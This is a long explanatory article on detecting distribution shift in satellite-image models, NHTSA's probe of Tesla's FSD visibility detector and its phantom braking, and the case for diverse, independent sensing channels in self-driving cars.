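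Averaging several models worked less well on satellite images. Under the heaviest cloud, it lowered calibration error by 0.18 for OLMo-Base but raised it by 0.03 for Prithvi, another satellite-trained model. One likely reason is that Lehmann and colleagues averaged five classifiers that shared one encoder, so all five lacked any information the encoder missed. Rabanser and Papernot instead trained five complete networks.

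### Estimating accuracy without labels

Before fixing anything, a team has to notice that accuracy has fallen, and new images arrive without labels. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a simple estimate called Average Thresholded Confidence:

1. Run the model on labelled images from the original source and record its accuracy. Suppose it gets 840 of 1,000 right.
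2. Find the threshold that exactly 840 of the 1,000 scores exceed. These need not be the 840 right answers.
3. Run the model on the new, unlabelled images and count the scores above the same threshold. If 700 of 1,000 exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 70%.

The method works if there are as many wrong answers above the threshold as right answers below it, so that the two kinds of exception cancel out. In the invented figures below, this is true under haze but not under thick cloud.

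| Out of 1,000 images | Clean | Haze | Thick cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above threshold, right | 790 | 640 | 300 |
| Above threshold, wrong | 50 | 60 | 300 |
| Below threshold, right | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Below threshold, wrong | 110 | 240 | 360 |
| Estimated accuracy | 84% | 70% | 60% |
| Actual accuracy | 84% | 70% | 34% |

Garg and colleagues' estimate was off by an average of 2.7 percentage points on a set of satellite images with a naturally occurring shift, compared with 12.8 points for simply averaging the model's confidence. The method did much worse when the new images showed kinds of object absent from training, with average errors between 6.6 and 18.3 points, although the alternatives they tested did even worse. Lehmann and colleagues did not try the method on their damaged images, but the confident errors they found there are the kind that would make the estimate too optimistic.

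Garg and colleagues also prove that no such method can work for every shift. An invented example shows why. A model labels bright images "land" and dark ones "water". In the original data, half the images show land, and all of these are bright. The other half show water, and sun glare makes half of these bright too, so the model is right 75% of the time. In a new batch, 90% of the images are bright.

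If two in three bright images still show land, the bright images the model gets right make up 60% of the batch and the dark ones 10%, so it is right 70% of the time. But the satellite may just be passing over more land, with glare as common over water as before. In that case, 80% of the images show land and 20% show water, half of those water images are bright, and the model is right 90% of the time. The images are identical in both cases, so nobody can work out from them alone whether the model is right 70% or 90% of the time without knowing, or assuming, what caused the change.

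Another common method, importance weighting, explicitly assumes a pure covariate shift. If snowy scenes are 5% of the labelled images and 20% of the new ones, each labelled snowy image gets four times the weight. The labelled set must include the conditions being weighted, so the method cannot correct for cloud if none of the labelled images are cloudy.

Later work has made modest progress. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that earlier methods relied entirely on the outputs of the model being tested, whose biases grow under distribution shift. They add a second, broadly trained model, CLIP, which matches images to text. They rescale CLIP's scores to resemble the tested model's, average the two sets of predictions with more weight on the more confident model, and measure how closely the tested model agrees with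 the average. They then use a threshold set on labelled data to convert that agreement into an estimated error rate.

The average error was 6.53 points, compared with 6.72 for the best existing method. With SigLIP as the second model, the error was 7.32, so the advantage depends on which second model a team picks. The reference is only partly independent, because it includes the first model's predictions. The method also still assumes a covariate shift. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), most research on such estimates has made strong assumptions about where the change comes from, although changes in the population and faults in the data can occur together.

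### Detectors, fresh labels and outside evidence

A shift detector has the easier task of checking whether new images differ from the training images. Some detectors compare whole batches statistically. Others measure how far an image's internal representation lies from those of its nearest training examples. Lehmann and colleagues recommend using such signals instead of the model's confidence. They name TARDIS, a detector that one of them had earlier helped to develop and test on 17 shifts in satellite images, but they report no detector results for their own damaged images.

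A detector can also flag a harmless change. The mildest blur altered every image in the study, yet the satellite-trained models' calibration error rose only from 0.03 to 0.05. Missing a harmful change is a particular risk for these models, because their representations move less when images are damaged, while their accuracy falls just as far. A detector that uses those representations may therefore have less evidence of a harmful change. It also needs its own threshold, and choosing that well requires examples of both harmful and harmless shifts.

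Fresh labels avoid all these assumptions. Garg and colleagues call them the straightforward approach but consider them prohibitively expensive, especially if conditions keep changing. That objection is fair for a precise estimate or a new threshold with a guarantee, which can take hundreds of labels, but detecting a collapse in accuracy takes far fewer. Suppose a team labels 20 random images from each new batch and raises an alarm if the model gets ten or fewer right. If accuracy is still 84%, a false alarm occurs about once in 2,300 batches. If accuracy has fallen to 34%, the check detects the drop 96% of the time. A team that can label 20 images per batch should probably start with this check and use detectors to decide which batches to check first.

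A labeller can't tell from the image alone what lies under solid cloud, so the label has to come from a later clear pass or a site visit. A second model such as CLIP has the same limit because it receives the same clouded pixels. Lehmann and colleagues describe SHRUG-FM, a system for mapping burn scars, floods and landslides that combines the model's uncertainty with geophysical data about the scene to decide whether to withhold an output. Satellite radar can measure the hidden ground itself because its signal passes through cloud.

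## Tesla's camera-only system and its detector of poor visibility

Car radar works in conditions that blind a camera, such as fog and dust. Tesla's cars used both radar and cameras until mid-2021, when the company began moving to a camera-only design called Tesla Vision. It also added software to detect when the cameras cannot see properly and warn the driver. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating nine crashes in which that software appears to have warned the driver too late or not at all.

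The cars were using Full Self-Driving, or FSD, which steers, accelerates and brakes but, despite its name, requires the driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla engineers reportedly warned Elon Musk, the chief executive, that rain or sunlight could blind the cameras and cause crashes, but he overruled them, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). An update also disabled the radar in older cars, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

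### Using the cameras to check the cameras

NHTSA calls the warning software a degradation detection system. It works as a gate on FSD as a whole, with the driver as the fallback. Judging by NHTSA's questions, the software produces a confidence value and alerts the driver when that value crosses a threshold.

Without radar, the system has to detect camera failures mainly from the camera images themselves. Some failures are easy to recognise, such as mud that blacks out part of the picture. Fog is harder to recognise because it removes contrast gradually with distance. A grey car 100 metres away can fade into the background while the nearby lane markings stay sharp, so the picture looks much like one of an empty road in dull weather. The satellite models often stayed confident on damaged images, and a driving network may do the same. Radar could reveal the mistake by detecting the car.

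Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the software also sometimes misses condensation between a camera's lens and its outer cover. This is Electrek's own claim, and NHTSA has not made it a finding.

A warning is useful only if it leaves time to act. Suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle at speed v, the driver takes t seconds to react, and the brakes then slow the car at a constant rate a. The car covers a distance of vt before the brakes act and v²/2a while they do. Dividing the total by v gives the latest moment for the warning, in seconds before the car would reach the obstacle:

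t + v / (2a)

At 65 mph (29 metres a second), a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs 3.6 seconds' warning, or about 104 metres, to stop. A driver who has looked away and takes 3 seconds to react needs 5.1 seconds' warning, or nearly 150 metres.

If fog hides everything beyond 80 metres, the software has to detect the fog itself, before it detects an obstacle or loses track of one. It then has to either warn the driver early or slow the car. The quicker driver could stop within 80 metres from about 55 mph, and the slower one from about 41 mph.

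### The nine crashes

NHTSA opened its first investigation, PE24031, in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026, when it published its conclusions in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), it had identified nine crashes. One killed a pedestrian in November 2023, and another injured one person. Ordinary conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust had reduced visibility.

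NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect the conditions impairing its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, with late or missing alerts. In each of those, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The main weakness of the design is that the same glare that hides the car ahead can also keep the poor-visibility detector from registering the glare. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one cause disables two safeguards that were supposed to be separate.

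Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the detector the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. This is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them, and Tesla claimed no effect on the other six.

A second document with the same title opens the next stage of the investigation, an engineering analysis numbered EA26002. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and six more incidents that may be related. In the document, NHTSA extends its concern to the detector "both as originally deployed and later updated". It did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

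The real number of crashes may be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes consistently, and the regulator believes this could have led to under-reporting. For example, a search for crashes in fog will miss any that weren't labelled as such. NHTSA had separately opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting after finding numerous reports that arrived several months or more after the crash (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025).

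The nine crashes show that the detector can fail in common conditions, and that Tesla's first attempt at a repair did not address most of the known cases. They do not show how often the detector fails, because investigators selected them for having gone wrong. Estimating that rate would require Tesla's records of ordinary drives, including those where the detector recognised fog in time and the driver took over safely. The crashes also do not show whether a car with radar, or a person driving without FSD, would have avoided the same collisions.

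Owners cannot easily supply that evidence either, and NHTSA lists no owner complaints behind the engineering analysis. Drivers notice when a car brakes for no reason, but when the detector misses glare, there is usually no sign of it unless something is in the car's way.

### What the regulator has asked

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, many of them about thresholds, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The requests show what an outsider would need to know to judge the detector, but they do not establish that any fault exists.

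NHTSA wants the confidence value at which each alert appears. It also wants to know how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD switches itself off. The total of these delays would show whether a driver could have had the 3.6 or 5.1 seconds in the example above. Another question is which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

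NHTSA asks for the classification cut-off and the number of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives for two versions of the detector, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. It asks for all four counts because a detector with high overall accuracy can still miss dangerous cases. The invented figures below describe a detector tested on 10,000 minutes of driving, 200 of them with badly impaired vision. A higher score means vision is more likely to be impaired.

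| Threshold | Impaired minutes detected | Impaired minutes missed | False alerts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 190 | 10 | 490 | 95.0% |
| 0.6 | 160 | 40 | 98 | 98.6% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 98.9% |

The strictest threshold has the best accuracy and almost no false alerts, but it misses half the dangerous minutes. If each miss counts as much as 20 false alerts, the weighted total of errors is 690 at a threshold of 0.3 and 2,010 at 0.9. But the 0.3 threshold gives 490 false alerts in 10,000 minutes, or about three an hour, and drivers would soon ignore them, as hospital staff ignore frequent false alarms.

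Tesla faces the same trade-off between false and missed detections. NHTSA asks about every update since April 2023 that reduced false detections or unnecessary braking in poor visibility. It asks how Tesla achieved the reduction, for instance by tuning a threshold or improving the labels, and how the rate of missed detections changed.

In the letter, NHTSA also states that a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and it asks for the reasons and any safety testing behind the change. A gentler alert can make sense if the old one often appeared without cause, but a driver looking away from the screen may miss a silent yellow message. The change could therefore weaken the fallback even if the detector's accuracy stayed the same.

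Drivers' expectations matter for the same reason. The regulator says the reported circumstances suggest that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD's view was impaired or that they had to step in. The regulator's letter quotes 15 public claims by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each is accurate. Tesla wrote in one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk wrote in another that it "can operate in all conditions", replying to a post with a video that described it as struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

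The most discussed request concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla gave NHTSA during the first investigation. The regulator says the document appears particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and asks for the related emails, test records and technical reports. Electrek argues that it "almost certainly" contains an analysis showing that radar catches what cameras miss, but acknowledges that its contents are unknown. That is a reasonable guess from the title and the regulator's description, but the document could be either a rigorous comparison on thousands of drives or one engineer's case for keeping the radar, and the test records would show which it is.

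NHTSA also asks for any tests in poor visibility from before and after the switch to cameras alone in 2021. These would be the most useful evidence, because comparing the same cars on the same roads, with and without radar, would show whether removing radar made the system worse in poor visibility, which the nine crashes do not establish.

### Braking for nothing

Some Teslas failed to detect vehicles in front of them, and others braked for vehicles that weren't there, a false positive that drivers call phantom braking.

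NHTSA began investigating unexpected braking in February 2022, when it had 314 complaints about Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. By May it had 758, according to its letter to Tesla (NHTSA, 2022). NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the investigation on 29 June 2026, gives final figures of 1,182 complaints to the regulator and about 25,900 in total, including those made to Tesla and excluding duplicates. That is roughly one complaint for every 27 cars in a population of 695,000.

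In a typical complaint, the car was on a fast road in sunshine, with shadows on the surface, when it lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely, and NHTSA identified no collisions. It closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said that closing it did not rule out a defect.

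Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 to address the problem. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. A drop this large makes it likely that the software improved, though some of it may reflect owners selling their cars or no longer bothering to complain. NHTSA also notes that complaints had risen around publicity such as the opening of its investigation.

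The updates' effect on the opposite error, failing to brake for real obstacles, is unknown. A developer can stop a car braking for shadows by teaching the network to recognise them, which makes its detection more accurate, or by requiring more evidence before the car brakes, which also delays braking for real obstacles. NHTSA's closing document gives no figures for missed obstacles. Its July request for information about trade-offs covers only updates from April 2023 onwards, so it excludes the two that Tesla released to fix phantom braking.

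Unnecessary braking can be more dangerous when traffic is close behind. OhMyGeek!'s *Tesla confirma que Autopilot estaba activado en dos choques fatales* (2026), which relays reporting by Electrek, describes two deaths in October 2025. Model 3 cars stopped on motorways with driver assistance engaged, and other vehicles hit them from behind. Nobody has established why the cars stopped. The system may have braked unnecessarily, or the drivers may have fallen ill or asleep. Both cars were 2020 models, outside the group NHTSA had investigated.

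### The case for cameras alone

Musk mainly argues that radar made the system worse. According to Jalopnik, he wrote on Twitter that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio. The argument makes some engineering sense because the radars common on cars at the time measured distance and speed well but direction poorly, so a bridge or overhead sign could look like a stopped vehicle in the lane. If the software cannot distinguish such false signals from real ones, removing the radar may make the car safer.

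In messages published by Electrek, Musk accepted that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but justified Tesla's choice to leave out radar by saying that no such radar existed. Electrek replies that high-resolution radar is now widely available. If so, his original reason no longer holds, although Tesla may have others.

The braking complaints also give this argument little support. If radar had been the main source of false alarms, removing it should have reduced unnecessary braking. Instead, NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's complaint and field data "aligned with the transition" to cameras alone, and complaints to the regulator began to rise in November 2021, a few months after the switch. But NHTSA's wording is vague, and new software often has faults unrelated to the choice of sensors. The later fall in complaints is better evidence for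 Tesla, because it suggests that a camera-only system can be trained not to brake for shadows.

A related argument for using only cameras is that it avoids conflicts between radar and camera. When radar reports an obstacle and the camera does not, the car needs a rule for deciding which to trust, and a poor rule can cause unnecessary braking or a missed obstacle. But such a disagreement also shows that one of the sensors is wrong, and the visibility detector in a camera-only car lacks that information.

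Musk also argues that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and a neural network should be enough. This is a good reason to think a camera-only car can drive well in clear conditions, but the argument is weaker for fog and glare, where people crash too. A careful driver notices when they can't see the road and slows down, while the nine crashes suggest that FSD does not always detect when visibility is poor. Even if cameras could match human drivers, another sensor might still prevent crashes that people cannot avoid.

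A simpler argument for leaving out radar is cost. If the part cost $50, an invented figure, equipping the 3.2 million vehicles under investigation would take about $160 million in parts, before software and repairs. Cheaper hardware can also bring driver assistance to more people, which improves safety if the system is safer than the driving it replaces. But the argument depends on the price of a suitable radar and the number of crashes it would prevent, and Tesla has published neither for its own cars.

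Tesla has said that its fleet covers half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 200 million a day, and that this lets FSD react safely to strange situations "no matter how rare". That much driving will certainly include fog and low sun, but the data helps the detector only if Tesla can find those moments and label them correctly. Tesla has told NHTSA that its labelling was limited. In July, NHTSA asked how many of the detector's training and test examples show fog, glare or dust.

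More images also can't supply detail that never reached the camera. A modest number of test cars with radar or lidar could provide some of the missing labels by showing when the cameras had missed something.

### Photon counting, newer software and the collision record

Tesla uses a technique it calls direct photon counting to counter glare. On an earnings call in April 2025, it described this as a breakthrough that prevents glare from reducing performance. The term appears to mean that the network uses the sensor's raw light readings instead of a picture processed for human eyes. Processing can remove detail from very bright and very dark areas, so the raw readings may well show a car that looks washed out in the processed picture.

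Photon counting can't recover detail from a part of the sensor that light has saturated, and in fog or dust, much of the light from the car ahead scatters before it reaches the lens. The technique might therefore solve many cases of glare but few cases of fog. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla which cars had it, what tests supported it and whether it would have helped in each crash.

Tesla began releasing a newer version of FSD, version 15, to a first group of customers on 21 November 2026. In the release notes, which appear in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions, partly due to a vision network trained on millions of internet videos. Tesla has not explained how it calculated that figure, according to *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı* in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. The notes mention better speed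 handling in bad weather, which could help if it means slowing down in fog, but they list no change to the visibility detector or its alerts.

They do list less strict monitoring of the driver's attention in the faster driving profiles. This makes the fallback less dependable, since a less attentive driver needs an earlier warning. A crash in Fairfield, California, in October 2026 may be an extreme example. A Tesla hit a parked patrol car, and Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played any part.

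Tesla's best evidence is its overall collision record. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports that cars using FSD travelled 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between collisions serious enough to set off an airbag. Tesla puts the US average at about 699,000 miles, but that includes older cars and different kinds of driving. Teslas driven manually with their safety features on travelled about 2.1 million miles between such collisions, so FSD went 2.4 to 2.7 times as far as they did.

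That is still a large difference, and if it were all due to the software, banning FSD because of nine crashes could lead to more deaths. But drivers may turn FSD off in difficult weather or on difficult roads, which would make it look safer than it is. US Senator Markey's office adds in a letter that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends the data, so Tesla's figures may undercount the worst crashes.

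A low overall collision rate can also hide a serious problem in rare conditions. Suppose that FSD has 60% fewer collisions than a manual driver on 99% of miles, and five times as many on the 1% with glare or fog. Its overall rate would be 0.99 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 5, or about 0.45 of the manual rate, so it would still look more than twice as safe. The overall record is therefore not enough to show whether the visibility detector works. Nor is it enough to show whether radar would help, since none of these comparisons includes an otherwise identical car with radar.

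### Where the investigation stands

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. A week earlier, Tesla asked for six more weeks to answer eight of the requests, and NHTSA agreed the next day (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The new deadline of 23 September applied to the requests about "Radar Saves Us", photon counting, the individual crashes, the alert thresholds and the trade-offs of reducing false positives. The answers about the softened alert and the detector's error counts were still due in August.

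The investigation had not led to a recall when Digital Trends reported on it after the Fairfield crash. According to Electrek, engineering analyses usually take up to 18 months, so this one would end around September 2027. NHTSA can then close the case or press for a recall. A software update could change the alerts and make cars slow down sooner, but newer Teslas have no radar for it to reactivate.

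Much of what Tesla has sent NHTSA may never become public. Tesla asked for its entire reply to one set of follow-up questions in 2025 to be confidential, so the reply has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). In March 2026, Tesla sought the same protection for data on eight crash reports, in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026). A federal judge later ruled, in a case brought by the Washington Post, that Tesla's crash narratives and software versions qualify as confidential, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). Without the software versions, outside researchers cannot tell whether a car that crashed in fog had the old detector or the updated one.

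## Cars with independent sensing channels: the argument for redundancy

A camera-only car has no second kind of measurement to check its cameras against. Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies vision chips and software to carmakers, proposes giving driverless cars two separate sensing channels, one using only cameras and the other using only radar and lidar. Each must perceive the road well enough for the car to drive safely without the other. Mobileye calls this True Redundancy, and in January 2020 it showed the camera channel alone driving a test car through Jerusalem.

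Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, sets out the reasoning. He worked at Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time. The argument has four premises:

1. Cameras, radar and lidar fail in different conditions.
2. The failures of the two channels are therefore nearly independent, meaning that a failure in one makes a failure in the other no more likely.
3. The rule that combines the channels preserves this benefit.
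4. Developers can test each channel separately, with far less driving than a test of the whole car would take.

If all four hold, two fairly good channels make one extremely reliable system, and the developer can prove it.

### One fused estimate or two separate ones

The more common design is sensor fusion in a single channel, which combines the data from every sensor into one estimate of the surroundings. Weast objects that such a system depends on all its sensors. If mud covers the front camera, the remaining data may not be enough, because nobody required the radar and lidar to work alone.

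Combining two sensing channels lets a car act on evidence that is too weak for either channel alone. Suppose an object ahead has a 0.5 probability of being a pedestrian. The camera channel raises this to 0.8, and the radar and lidar channel, using independent evidence, also raises it to 0.8. If each channel brakes only above 0.9, neither does. A fused system can multiply the two channels' odds, 4 to 1 each, to get 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94, so it brakes at the same threshold.

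Fused systems can also cope with some mud. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reviews designs that give less weight to degraded data or keep working when a sensor drops out. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues point out that these designs mask the problem without identifying the faulty sensor. Separate channels don't identify it either, but their disagreement shows that something is wrong.

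Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its sixth-generation system, announced in August 2024, has 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and external microphones. The previous generation had 29 cameras and five lidars. Waymo says its main software fuses data from cameras, lidar and radar, and that a backup system independently checks for imminent collisions. The design therefore does not rely on two channels that can each drive the car alone.

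Requiring each sensing channel to be able to drive the car alone is demanding. Radar and lidar cannot detect the colour of a traffic light, so a car that has lost its cameras cannot drive normally through a junction. A map can at least show where the lights are. In safety-argument templates written for a UK defence laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) suggest limiting a car's speed when it fails to detect a light where one is expected. But if both channels use the same map, an error in it affects both.

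### What glare, fog, darkness and rain do to each sensor

The table combines calculated signal losses with road and track results for automatic emergency braking. The fog figures use two standard formulas from the software that Possenti and colleagues wrote to simulate sensor faults. If V is the visibility in metres, fog has an extinction coefficient σ = 3.912/V. The contrast of an object at distance r falls to exp(−σr) of its original value. A lidar signal falls to exp(−2σr), because the light travels there and back. The radar figure comes from the International Telecommunication Union's rain formula, which Possenti and colleagues also use.

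In 2022, the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported that emergency braking with pedestrian detection cut pedestrian crashes by about a quarter overall, but found no evidence that it helped on dark roads without street lights. In 2021, the US motoring association AAA sprayed water on the windscreens of test cars as they approached a stationary target.

| Condition | Camera | Radar | Lidar |
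|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | Saturates part of the image and can hide a vehicle | No effect | Adds noise, which can hide weak returns |
| Fog, 100 m visibility | A car 50 m away keeps 14% of its contrast | Little effect | Returns from 50 m fall to 2% of their strength in clear air |
| Darkness | No evidence of fewer pedestrian crashes on unlit roads | No effect | No loss, since lidar supplies its own light |
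| Rain | Cars hit the target in 17% of runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph | At 25 mm an hour, echoes from 100 m lose about 40% of their power | Shorter range, fewer returns and some false ones from raindrops |

The braking results come from whole systems, some with radar as well as a camera, so they are only a rough guide to how cameras perform. The calculated figures give signal strength, not the distance at which a detector fails. Losing 40% of a radar echo has a modest effect because echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance. A car 100 metres away in heavy rain returns about as much power as one 114 metres away in dry air.

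The table supports the claim that the three kinds of sensor have different weaknesses, especially in darkness and glare. But fog weakens both cameras and lidar, so in thick fog Mobileye's second channel relies mostly on radar. Radar gives the coarsest picture of the three, and a channel that drives safely with radar and lidar may not drive safely with radar alone.

Possenti and colleagues list many other weaknesses that cameras, lidar and radar share. Rain, snow, airborne dust and dirt on the protective covers can degrade all three. Vibration that misaligns the sensors, timing errors in their data, and a crash in a software driver or communication link can do the same. Gradual misalignment is particularly hard to notice because all the sensors keep working while their measurements slowly stop matching.

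These entries show that each type of sensor is susceptible, but not that they all fail at once. A film of water that blurs a camera may only slightly weaken a radar signal. The taxonomy describes the effects without measuring them, and the researchers constructed its combined faults, such as a misaligned sensor in fog. It is a good list of what a developer has to test, but it does not show how often two channels fail together.

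### What a small correlation costs

Suppose each channel misses 1 obstacle in 10,000. If the misses are independent, the chance that both channels miss the same obstacle is the product of the two rates, or 1 in 100 million.

Correlation measures how far failures coincide. It is 0 when they are independent and 1 when the two channels always fail together. If both channels have the same miss rate p and their misses have correlation ρ, then

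chance that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p).

When p is small, this is close to p² + ρp, the form used in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021). As p shrinks, the second term soon dominates.

| Correlation | Chance that both miss | Fewer misses than one channel alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | 10,000 times |
| 0.01 | about 1 in a million | about 100 times |
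| 0.25 | about 1 in 40,000 | 4 times |
| 0.6 | about 1 in 17,000 | 1.7 times |

If the two channels' misses have a correlation of only 0.01, then when one channel misses an obstacle, the other also misses it about 1% of the time, instead of the 0.01% expected if their misses were independent.

Bad weather can easily produce this much correlation, even between channels that have nothing else in common. Suppose 1% of obstacles appear in sleet, and each channel misses 1 in 100 of those and none of the rest. Each channel's overall miss rate is then 1 in 10,000. In sleet, both channels miss 1 obstacle in 10,000, so the overall rate of joint misses is 1 in a million. A developer who multiplied the two overall rates would get 1 in 100 million, which is 100 times too low.

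Two channels can also fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If the camera channel fails only in glare and the radar–lidar channel only in sleet, and the two conditions never coincide, the channels never miss the same obstacle. Diversity, which means using different methods to obtain the same information, is valuable because it can separate failures in this way. Adding a second camera cannot separate failures caused by glare or fog.

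### Neural networks that make the same mistakes

The two channels use different sensors, but both interpret the data with neural networks, which can make errors on similar inputs. Gottschalk and colleagues measured how often pairs of networks made errors on the same images, using handwritten letters and small photographs of animals and machines. When the networks had the same training data and design, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 for photographs. Separate training data reduced it to about 0.58 and 0.65. Changing the network's design or starting values made almost no difference.

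In one experiment, five networks were each wrong on about 9% of letters. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on about 1 letter in 170,000. Because their errors were correlated, all five were wrong on 4% of letters.

The researchers also sorted the images by how confident the networks were. For the images the networks were most confident about, the correlation between their errors was close to 1, even when they were trained on separate data. For the images they were least confident about, it was about 0.25. Confident agreement between two networks is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. One likely reason for the high correlation is that some images look so much like the wrong letter that any network would misread them.

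Training the networks to make different mistakes helped only a little. A moderate penalty for shared errors reduced the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy from 93.5% to almost 94.5%. An extreme penalty brought the correlation below 0.3 but cut the networks' average accuracy from 91% to about 72%.

Mobileye's supporters can fairly reply that these networks all received the same picture, while radar and lidar measure different things. Another of the experiments supports them. Five networks each viewed three-dimensional models of handwritten digits from a different angle, and the average correlation fell to about 0.25. Each network was much less accurate than the earlier ones, with error rates of 18–30%, yet all five were wrong together on only 3% of digits. Different inputs helped, although if the errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong together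 on only about 0.1%.

Gottschalk and colleagues say that their findings do not directly apply to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ far more than two views of a digit. The correlation between real channels could be much lower. But it would have to be around 0.0001 or less to get close to 1 joint miss in 100 million in the example above, and physical differences between the sensors are not enough to show that it is that low. For example, both channels might learn from labels made by the same annotators, who overlooked the same unusual objects.

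Redundancy can still be worthwhile when the channels are not fully independent. At a correlation of 0.01, the second channel removes 99% of the misses, and even at 0.25 it removes three-quarters. At 0.25, though, a company could remove more misses by making its cameras ten times as reliable, if it can. The case for a second channel therefore depends heavily on this correlation, which developers rarely publish.

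### Three identical probes on Air France 447

Aviation has a well-known example of redundancy without diversity. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Its three Pitot probes, tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air, were all the same model. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in 2012 that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes, so the measured speeds no longer agreed.

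This was another common-cause failure. Suppose each probe breaks on 1 flight in 10,000, independently of the others, and ice blocks all three on 1 flight in a million. Independent faults would disable all three on only 1 flight in a trillion, so ice is a million times more likely to disable them, and adding a fourth identical probe would make almost no difference.

The aircraft's flight computers compared the three speeds and discarded any one that diverged from the other two. If the remaining two then disagreed, the computers rejected both. This protects against one broken probe, but if two probes ice over in the same way, the computers may discard the only correct reading.

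On flight 447, the computers detected the disagreement. The autopilot disconnected, and the controls switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections. Valid speed readings returned within about a minute, but by then one of the pilots had pulled the nose up and the aircraft was losing speed. It stalled and hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

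After the crash, European regulators required affected A330s and A340s to carry at least two probes from a different manufacturer. This is a weak form of diversity, because both makes of probe measure the same pressure through an opening that ice can block. The established procedure for unreliable airspeed offers more diversity, because pilots set a known nose angle and engine thrust that together keep the aircraft at a safe speed without using the probes.

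The accident is a good argument against treating sensors of the same type as independent. It is less relevant to Mobileye's design, whose channels use different physics. A driverless car also has no crew to take over, so its software has to decide what to do when the two channels disagree.

### Combining two channels, or three

The simplest rule for braking is "either", under which the car brakes if at least one channel detects an obstacle. Under a "both" rule, the car brakes only if two channels agree that there is an obstacle. With three channels, such as camera, radar and lidar used separately, the car can brake when at least two detect an obstacle.

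The table assumes that each channel misses 1 real obstacle in 10,000 and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 moments when the road is clear. It gives misses per 100 million obstacles and false alarms per 100 million clear moments.

| Rule | Misses, independent | False alarms, independent | Misses, correlation 0.01 | False alarms, correlation 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
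| Either of two | 1 | 20,000 | 101 | 19,900 |
| Both of two | 20,000 | 1 | 19,900 | 101 |
| Two of three | 3 | 3 | 101–303 | 101–303 |

The ranges in the last row depend on how often all three channels fail together. Of the three rules, only the majority rule greatly reduces both kinds of error, but it needs three channels, each reliable enough to vote.

An "either" rule almost eliminates misses if the channels are independent, but it doubles the false alarms. At one braking decision a second, 20,000 false alarms per 100 million decisions means one every 83 minutes. Weast considers false alarms mainly a matter of comfort, because unnecessary braking causes no crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. That is a large assumption on a busy motorway, where drivers often follow too closely, as he notes elsewhere in the paper. Gottschalk and colleagues warn that braking whenever any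 one of several networks detects a pedestrian could be impractical because of the false alarms.

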